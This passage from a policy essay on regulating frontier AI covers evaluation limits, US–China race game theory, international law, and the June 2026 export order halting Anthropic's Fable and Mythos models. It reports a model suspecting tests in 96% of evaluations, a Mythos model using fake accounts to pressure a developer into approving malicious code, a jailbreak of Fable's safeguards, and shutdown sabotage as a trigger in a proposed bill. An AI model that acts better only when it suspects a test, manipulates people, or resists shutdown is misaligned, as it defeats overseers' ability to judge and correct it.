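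METR had reached a similar verdict on a different danger in the spring, when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). The argument relied partly on a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had since appeared, and said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

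In both reviews, outside experts accepted a company's conclusion but not its proof. That is reassuring about the models of early and mid-2026, but much less so about their successors. If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to be dangerous, that argument stops applying as models become more capable.

### Models that suspect a test

A further weakness of testing how a model behaves is that the model may suspect it is being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on an alignment evaluation, which tested whether a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 acted as its developers intended. In 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation.

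The danger is a model that can tell tests from real use and acts differently in each. A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure that it is, and neither suspicion nor certainty shows that it behaved better as a result. A model that suspected a test just as often in real use might behave equally well there.

A regulator can calculate how much weaker test results are as evidence if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Suppose officials run 1,000 tests and see no misconduct. If every test is informative, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But if the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one 96% of the time, only 40 of the tests are informative. Officials can then rule out only a misconduct rate above about 7%. It is pessimistic to assume that the model always behaves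 well when it suspects a test, but officials cannot rule this out from the results alone.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that during one of the institute's evaluations, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found it the most aggressive model they had tested, and newer models did better. They disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. A regulator who saw only the scores could not tell which explanation was right, and so could not tell whether the newer models were safer.

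Tests remain useful for finding problems. If a model hacks a server or helps develop a pathogen during an evaluation, officials have learned that it can do so, whether or not it detected the test. But a law should not let a developer release a model just because it passed its tests. Officials also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary work, access to its internals, and safeguards that would limit the damage if the tests missed something.

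### What a usable definition would need

A statute could define each dangerous ability as precisely as the Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI, including the comparison group and the share of tasks. For example, it could cover AI that doubles the pace of progress, as Anthropic's policy does, rather than AI that "greatly" accelerates research. It could also specify who measures the pace and against what earlier period.

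The definition should also specify which version of a system counts. Officials ought to judge a model by what it can do with its refusals removed and with as much computation as a well-funded user could give it. Otherwise the developer could submit a more restricted version than the one an attacker might obtain. The definition has to cover models the developer never releases, too.

If the statute also presumes that borderline models are covered unless the developer can prove otherwise, as it might when setting a trigger for regulatory scrutiny, it will include some harmless ones. That is tolerable if the consequence is an inspection, but much less so if it is a prison sentence.

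Regulators could therefore use a low compute threshold to decide who must register and submit to testing, and specific abilities to decide which models face restrictions. An agency would update both. Criminal penalties would apply only if a company continued after officials had told it that a particular model was covered. An engineer would then know before she started work whether it was a crime, which she cannot tell from the phrase "could lead to".

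For dangers that nobody had thought to test for, the agency would still need a standby power.

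## Whether one country's rules can reduce a global risk

Even a well-drafted law would govern only the developers within a country's reach. Suppose the United States passed a strict licensing law and its developers slowed down. Chinese developers could carry on, take the lead and build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a year later. The world would face the same risk, but less careful people would make the final decisions, and the United States would have less influence over them. If this is right, the law would do more harm than good.

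Scribner reports the worry that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), American laboratories and policymakers share this worry, although many people at those laboratories also want everyone to slow down.

### The race as a game

Suppose two countries can each race to develop advanced AI or be careful, and their gains in wealth and security are scored in invented units. If both are careful, each gets 50. If only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 45. In this prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 45 when they could have had 50.

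Now suppose that racing can end in a loss of control over AI. The chance is 10% if one country races, 12% if both do, and zero if neither does. Both governments believe that losing control would leave each of them 500 worse off, no matter whose developers were responsible. A country that races alone now expects 80 − (10% × 500) = 30.

| One country | Its rival | Payoff to the first country, ignoring the danger | Payoff if losing control costs each side 500 |
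|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 |
| Races | Careful | 80 | 30 |
| Careful | Races | 20 | −30 |
| Races | Races | 45 | −15 |

A government now does better by being careful if its rival is careful, since 50 is better than 30, but it still does better by racing if its rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, in which neither government wants a race but each will join one if it expects the other to. On these figures, a government should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 43% likely to be careful. If each side would lose 2,000 from losing control, being careful would be better even against a rival that raced.

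Restraint requires both governments to believe the danger is large, however. A government that puts the loss at 100 instead of 500 will race whatever the other does, and so will one that thinks the chance of losing control is a fifth as large. The other government, knowing this, will race too. Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe can therefore cause a race whose result both governments would hate.

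The example also supports part of the objection, because a country that is careful while its rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 12% to 10%. Holding back its own developers could raise the chance if they were more cautious than the rival's and would otherwise have reached the dangerous stage first.

### How far behind China is

Few proposed rules would stop American developers completely, so it matters how long their lead would last under a milder rule. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each leading open-weight model. On December 3, the best Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make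 the real gap longer.

Other measures give larger figures. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Barry finds a longer gap for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can't train on secret questions, so the longer figure may be the better guide to general ability.

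If two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace, a leader that is three months ahead loses its lead in three months if it stops completely, in six months if it moves at half speed, and in 30 months if a rule slows it by only 10%. With an eight-month lead, the 10% slowdown would take 80 months to erase it. A fixed delay reduces the lead even less. If tests held back every American model by 30 days while the developers kept working, the American lead in publicly released models would shrink by 30 days in total, not by 30 days per model. The objection that regulation would let a rival catch up is therefore strong against a long pause by one country but weak against incident reports, audits and short reviews.

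### How much of the progress is copied

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep their pace if American ones slowed down. Whether they would depends partly on how much they rely on distilling American models. In September 2026, according to The Next Web, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

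If the official is right, the race objection is much weaker, because Chinese developers can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, and an American slowdown would slow China as well. If the other two are right, Chinese developers would lose some speed but carry on. They do have methods of their own, such as the reinforcement-learning technique that DeepSeek published and used for its 2025 reasoning model. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because only the companies know who queried their models and what the Chinese laboratories trained on.

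American companies could make copying their models harder by checking the identity of heavy users. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on distillation but says it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to statements quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

### What one government can do alone

A national law can end the race among a country's own companies. American laboratories compete with one another as well as with China, and a rule that binds them all lets each slow down without falling behind its American competitors. The laboratories might welcome such a rule. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12 the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development. Without a law, an agreement among them to slow down might violate antitrust rules.

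Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An American rule for large data centers would therefore apply to most of the world's AI computing, including the capacity foreign companies rent there. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers' large training runs.

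Export controls are meant to preserve that advantage. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, so a few allied governments can control the supply. But China has stayed within months of the lead with about a seventh as much computing power. The controls probably do more to limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run than how good the model is, and the number of copies would matter a lot if AI systems took over AI research. The controls also give China a reason to build its own chips and to distrust American offers. The June order against Anthropic's models shows that a government can restrict exports of models as well as chips.

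A government can also make foreign developers meet its safety rules before they sell to its citizens, as the European Union can under the AI Act. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 similarly restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that did not join. Such rules work best on companies that want access to the market. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, Italians could still download the company's open-weight models. Losing a market would also not deter a laboratory that kept its most dangerous model for internal use.

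Finally, a government can offer its rival limits that the rival can check. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined a treaty against them in 1972. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its program. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases and watch its missiles being destroyed. For AI, inspectors could count the chips in a large data center and examine records of how it used them. They would have more trouble detecting a better training method, and each side would fear that the other's inspectors had come to steal secrets. In the assurance game, though, inspections need only make each government confident enough that the other is being careful.

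### What China requires of its developers

The objection also assumes that Chinese developers would be less careful. China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so they probably don't cover internal research models.

A 2024 technical standard sets the tests for the security assessment that public chatbots must pass. Developers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from subverting state power to discrimination and commercial violations. A separate set contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. These tests do little to measure whether a model could escape its developer's control. A government-backed safety framework published in September 2025 covers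 loss of control but is not binding.

Chinese law does little about existential risk, which supports the objection. But Chinese officials already must approve models before release, which no American agency routinely does. If China's leaders came to fear losing control of AI, they could probably add new tests quickly. The ruling party also has its own reasons for that fear, since it already works hard to control what chatbots say.

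### Attempts at an agreement

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Dean Ball, who supports private audits and now works at OpenAI, also signed and called it negligent not to plan how to slow down.

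The statement is not binding, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it does not call for a pause. The signers want governments to be able to slow development if they later need to. Nate Soares objects that the wording plays down the danger, since "emerging risks" could mean either today's break-ins or the end of humanity. Mowshowitz thinks the ambiguity is deliberate and wise, because it let people with different fears sign. Treaty negotiators would have to resolve the ambiguity by specifying what would trigger a slowdown and how large it would be.

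In September, state lawmakers asked AI companies to act without waiting for governments. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), calls on the companies to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders can verify, but it doesn't oblige them to do so.

The talks between Presidents Trump and Xi matter more, because an agreement between the two countries would cover about four-fifths of the computing capacity in Epoch's figures. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. When the presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military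 decisions that use AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements. The incident channel could be useful, because a government that quickly learns of a rival's accident is less likely to mistake it for an attack, but none of these steps limits what either country's developers may build.

Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who has no power to compel countries to act, called on them to develop a global framework for AI risks within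 a year, with independent oversight.

### Whether international law already requires regulation

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states, without a new agreement, to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues start from the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law that covers more than the environment. Treaties on climate, fisheries, chemicals and biotechnology include it, and in 2011 the seabed chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal saw a "trend" toward making it customary law, which binds even states that have signed no treaty. But a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognized it as customary law. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes, where they also cite a scholar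 who thinks the principle applies only to the environment.

The principle must also require action, not just permit it. The 1992 Rio Declaration forbids states to use scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, which could create a duty to act or only rule out one excuse for not acting. The best support for a duty comes from the same seabed chamber, which held that states must take precautions once there are "plausible indications" of a risk. Druzin and colleagues would go further and keep AI products off the market until developers fully understand their dangers, but they concede that shifting the burden of proof in this way lacks sufficient international support.

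Druzin and colleagues also appeal to the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, holds that states must protect people against "reasonably foreseeable" threats, including those from private companies. To show that the threat can be distant, Druzin and colleagues cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders about Australia's response to rising seas. The committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away in that case, but did not find that Australia had violated the right to life. They also rely on European rulings about dangerous activities, such as one on a rubbish tip near Istanbul where a methane explosion killed 39 people two years after an expert report had warned the authorities. A court might treat the warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the AI companies as similar notice, but it would have to decide between experts who disagree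 about whether the danger exists.

Even if every step of the argument holds, the duty leaves states considerable freedom. The European Court of Human Rights expects them to regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, but largely lets them decide how. A government could argue that California's disclosure rules are enough, and Druzin and colleagues do not specify which rules would be enough.

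Enforcement would be hardest against China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. China has never ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The United States has, but it does not accept the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. Neither country is subject to the European Court of Human Rights. Druzin and colleagues respond that the right to life is also customary law, which binds every state. That may be correct, but it gives victims no court in which to sue either government. A case against Britain or France would be easier to bring but would do little to slow the AI race.

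The weaker reading of the precautionary principle, that it permits precautions, may be more useful to a country acting alone. If a government barred an untested foreign model from its market, the developer's home country might bring a trade complaint. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal body upheld France's ban on asbestos and said that a government may rely on a respected minority of scientists. The European Union had lost an earlier case over hormone-treated beef because it had not based its ban on a proper risk assessment. A government that wanted to exclude a dangerous model would be wise to have its own experts assess the risk first.

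## Who should hold the power and how it could be misused

In June 2026 the US government forced two frontier models off the market without publishing any assessment of their risks, the clearest case so far of a government halting leading AI models. Officials were worried about cybersecurity, not extinction, but a government that feared something worse might use the same powers.

### The order against Anthropic

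Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

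Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that somebody had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It had seen the technique used to find a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that if such a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

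The government's side of the story came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when Anthropic refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

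Later evidence favors Anthropic on the technical point, though most of it comes from Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify several flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Every model Anthropic then tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. This suggests the reported jailbreak added little danger, but it doesn't rule out a worse one.

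On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for research.

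### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick had sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs an export license. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The first, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second ground odd, because the order applied to citizens of every foreign country.

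It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Fable's users send a question and get an answer, but never receive the model's weights or code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under that law, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

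Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by distilling its answers. But under the export rules, showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it. Rozenshtein considers the government's theory plausible for a different reason: an answer that helps somebody build a hacking tool may itself be controlled technology. That would justify controlling such answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block them.

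Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 because its developers included Canadians working from Canada. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government therefore kept its power, and no court decided whether that power was legal.

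### Speed without reasons

The order shows that an official can stop a commercial model in an evening, which is faster than any licensing body is likely to act. That speed would matter in an emergency. But the order restricted foreigners' access and left Anthropic's American staff free to keep working with the models, so it would have done little about a system that escaped during an internal test.

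The public still cannot judge the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing center. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers have since tested both Fable's original safeguards and the new ones, and agree that both are extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers found the original safeguards strong, although the order had treated them as inadequate. They may have judged them differently on June 12, but outsiders cannot tell without a published finding.

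On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his reasons. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what standard he applied, whether other models had the same ability, whether the company had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order. They also asked whether he followed the interagency and public-notice process in the 2018 Act. Kessler later said that no interagency review had taken place and that such letters did not require one.

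The secrecy was most damaging because the administration had already punished the same company. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally. She found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its criticism and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its models (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). A narrower case was still pending in another court.

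That ruling does not show that the June order was also retaliation. Commerce is a different department, and it lifted the order within three weeks. Mayer Brown notes that another developer limited a new release at the government's request in late June, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. But when a department publishes no standard, it is very hard to tell whether it acted for safety or in retaliation.

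### Where to put the authority

The table rates five possible homes for the power to test and halt models. The ratings are rough judgments about American institutions.

| Home | Expertise | Speed | Independence | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New department | Has to be hired | Slow to start, then fast | Low | High |
| Existing agency | Partial | Hours or days | Low | Moderate |
| Testing institute | Best | Fast, but cannot issue orders | Moderate | Moderate |
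| Security agency | Strong on hacking | Hours or days | Low | Low |
| Courts | Little | Weeks to years | High | Moderate |

A new department, such as the one in the Sanders–Casar bill, would have a clear job and a secretary whom the Senate confirms and Congress can question, but it would take years to work well. The Department of Homeland Security opened in 2003, and part of its reorganization was still on Congress's list of high-risk programs more than a decade later. The president can also dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. Congress has traditionally limited that control by using commissions with several members and fixed terms, but this protection is weaker than it used to be. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove commissioners while their lawsuits continued.

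An existing agency can act immediately, but it tends to apply old powers to problems they weren't designed for. The US Commerce Department, for example, treated the use of a chatbot as an export because export control was the power it had. The department's mission also includes promoting American industry, which can conflict with safety.

Testing institutes employ the people best able to judge a model. Their lack of power helps them recruit researchers and win companies' cooperation, and they might lose some of both if they could shut down a product. But CAISI is weakened by being inside the Commerce Department, because a secretary can cite its work without publishing it. Congress addressed a similar problem in 1974, when it separated the board that investigates air crashes from the Transportation Department, which regulates airlines. The board's findings can embarrass the regulator, although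 it has no power to ground airplanes.

A security agency such as the NSA can handle classified evidence and understands hacking better than any civilian body, but it also wants to use the models itself. The Next Web reports that the administration had opposed wider civilian access to Mythos while the NSA went on using it. An agency that gathers intelligence by exploiting software flaws has a reason to keep others from getting the best tool for finding those flaws. It should advise on the threat, but another body should decide who gets the model.

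Courts are the most independent option, and they can act faster than their reputation suggests. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures in the same month that Anthropic sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). But judges can act only when somebody brings a case, and few could assess a jailbreak without help.

No single body does well on all four counts, so dividing the work seems best. A testing institute would make the technical finding, an agency with a clear statute would issue the order, and a court would review it within days. This would slow the response a little, but an official who wanted to punish a company would need an honest engineer to support the technical finding.

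### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23. The bill would give the secretary of homeland security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency, emergency power to order a developer to restrict or shut down a model. The secretary would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, and the secretary would report it to Congress. A developer that defied the order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

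A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The model would stay off during reconsideration. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. This process is much clearer than the one Anthropic got, but the bill sets no time limit on an order.

The bill covers loss of control rather than jailbreaks. The secretary could act only after an incident, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. The bill would probably not have authorized the June order, since nobody alleged that Fable had done either.

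The bill might also have missed the Hugging Face break-in. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and it applies only to technology that a company makes available to others, which leaves out internal research models. A court might find that agents attacking a real company were no longer in a test, but the bill still wouldn't cover internal models. Legislators could fix this by covering any model above the cost threshold, whether or not it has been released.

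### What American courts would ask

If Congress gives an agency only a broad mandate to address AI, courts may strike down some of its orders. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 to reject federal limits on power plant emissions. A general law on product safety or trade would therefore be a weak legal basis for halting frontier training. The doctrine may have less force where officials invoke national security, since Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied it in that context. This gives an administration a reason to describe AI safety as a security matter.

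Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in a case about a law that let officials require herring boats to carry monitors but did not clearly say that the owners had to pay for them. Judges now decide for themselves what an unclear law means. If Legion had continued its case, the court would have had no duty to accept Commerce's view that using a model is an export.

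Agencies can still have flexible powers if Congress grants them in plain words. The Kill Switch Act, for example, requires the secretary to update the definition of a covered model every year and lists the factors to consider. Its fines may be more vulnerable to legal challenge. In another 2024 case, the Court held that defendants are entitled to a jury trial when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks civil penalties for fraud. A developer facing a fine under the Act might claim the same right.

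Unusually, the 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute people ordinarily use to challenge agencies for acting without good reason. A plaintiff can still argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but a court may be unable to review whether the evidence supported the decision. This limited review makes export controls attractive to officials who want to act quickly, but it also makes them a poor permanent basis for regulating AI safety.

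Free-speech claims can restrict regulators more than many of them expect. In the 1990s a mathematician challenged rules that required a license to publish his encryption program abroad. *Judge Patel's decision*, hosted by the civil liberties group EFF, overturned parts of the arms-export rules as unconstitutional. Developers could use the same argument to defend publishing a model's weights, but it is less clear that it protects a chatbot's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat such answers as speech.

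Reporting duties can also raise free speech concerns. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated controversial content. A duty to report test results or accidents is easier to defend because it covers facts rather than opinions. Lawmakers would be wise to limit reporting duties to facts.

### Proportionality in the European Union

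European courts are more likely to ask whether a milder measure would have worked. EU law requires public measures to be proportionate, which means suitable for a legitimate aim, no more restrictive than necessary, and not excessive in relation to that aim. Officials must generally hear a company before deciding against it, and they must give reasons.

Regulators can still take precautions. In 1998 the EU banned an antibiotic in animal feed because it feared the drug would make human infections harder to treat, although its own scientific committee had seen no immediate risk. The manufacturer, Pfizer, sued and lost in 2002. The court held that officials need not wait for proof of harm, but must have a scientific risk assessment and cannot act on a purely hypothetical danger. It also gave them considerable freedom to judge complex technical questions.

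Suppose the European Commission had issued the order against Fable. The company would ask why the Commission had not just required it to block security-related requests, or send them to an older model, while it repaired the filter. The Commission might answer that it could not trust any filter for the moment. That could justify a halt of a few days, but each further week would need better evidence.

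The proportionality test is harder to apply to extinction risk. Almost any restriction looks proportionate if the alternative is the end of humanity, so the result depends on whether judges find the danger more than hypothetical. European cases can also take years, and bringing one doesn't automatically suspend the regulator's decision, so a company may win after its model has become obsolete.

### Whether Washington should override the states

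A federal law can preempt, or override, state laws. President Trump and much of the industry want this for AI so that companies face one set of rules instead of 50.

Congress has not agreed to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but the House majority leader conceded in December that it "wasn't the best place", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). That month Trump issued an executive order, which cannot repeal state laws. It directs agencies to challenge them, and the White House has also pressured Republicans in states such as Florida and Utah, as MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes.

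In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to enact a national AI framework by the end of the year, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would override state laws on developers' liability without creating a new federal regulator. In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan followed with a House draft, the Great American AI Act. It would temporarily limit some state regulation, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026). Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argues that no version will pass without support from both parties.

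Lawmakers still had no consensus in late July, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The bipartisan Senate talks then stalled in September, so California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act still stand.

A single national standard makes sense because the danger crosses every border and states can't read classified intelligence. But preempting state laws without a federal replacement would remove most existing binding rules. State officials are also a check on a federal government that has been captured or is retaliating against its opponents. A reasonable compromise would override a state duty only where a federal duty of the same kind is already in force.

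### Capture by the companies

Critics of regulation warn that large companies come to control the bodies that supervise them. AI regulators would be especially vulnerable to this, since a handful of companies employ most of the experts, own the models and could hire any official who proves good at the job. In aviation, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

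A captured regulator could be worse than none if its approval persuaded everyone else to stop looking for risks. A government without its own testers also has to rely on whichever company speaks to it first. In the case of the June order, Amazon, which sells its own AI models as well as Anthropic's, reportedly supplied the warning, though it may have acted entirely responsibly.

The risk of capture is a reason to build a better authority rather than go without one, because companies without a regulator already write their own rules. The FAA delegated so much work partly because it lacked the staff to do it. Independent funding would help. American drug companies pay fees that cover nearly half the Food and Drug Administration's budget, but the agency negotiates the terms with them every five years. For AI, Congress could set a levy on large computing clusters by formula, so that the authority's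 income did not depend on approving models or pleasing five companies. A hostile Congress could still cut this funding. Limiting how soon staff can leave the authority to work for a developer would also help, although it would make recruitment harder.

### Too much power in the state

The opposite fear is that regulation gives the government control of AI. An authority that can shut down any leading model can use that power to demand favors from the company that runs it. Officials might insist on unrestricted military use, take the best models for themselves and deny critics access to them. In the worst case, a government with superintelligence and no rivals could make itself impossible to remove, which is one of the existential risks that regulation is supposed to prevent.

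The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows that this concern is more than theoretical, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Kessler's testimony adds to the concern. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with a voluntary program, he said that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

But the Pentagon didn't need an AI regulator to do any of this. Governments already have export controls, procurement rules and emergency laws, and a good statute could narrow the grounds on which they use them. Power could also become concentrated without regulation, because a single company with superintelligence could become impossible to remove from power. The law could let the regulator consider only safety, bar it from attaching unrelated conditions to a license, and apply the same tests to models that the government builds or buys. A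 company that suspected a political motive would need quick access to a judge, as Anthropic had in March.

### Emergency powers that stay

Governments often keep emergency powers long after the crisis. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Trump did in 2019 over the emergency at the Mexican border. Emergency powers over AI would be especially prone to this, because nobody could declare the danger over and each new model would be a reason to keep them.

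Some powers do end, such as most of the temporary measures in Britain's Coronavirus Act, which had a two-year limit and expired in March 2022. The June order lasted 18 days, but its influence has continued. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* treats Anthropic's promises to report misuse and coordinate future launches as conditions of Fable's return, and those promises have no obvious end date.

A time limit works best if officials need stronger evidence for each extension. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model might cause $50 billion of damage, which halting it would prevent. A three-day halt that costs $50 million is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is above 0.1%. A three-month halt that costs $1.5 billion needs a chance above 3%, and a permanent withdrawal that costs $20 billion needs one above 40%. An official could therefore order a halt of a few days on a credible warning,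 but would have to persuade a court to extend it.

If the feared loss is extinction, the same arithmetic would justify a long halt on very slight evidence. An official who wanted to abuse the power would have a strong reason to claim that fear, so a judge should examine the evidence for the danger before considering its size. But the order should not lapse because the court is busy, since that could release a dangerous model by accident. The judge could extend it for a few days while deciding.

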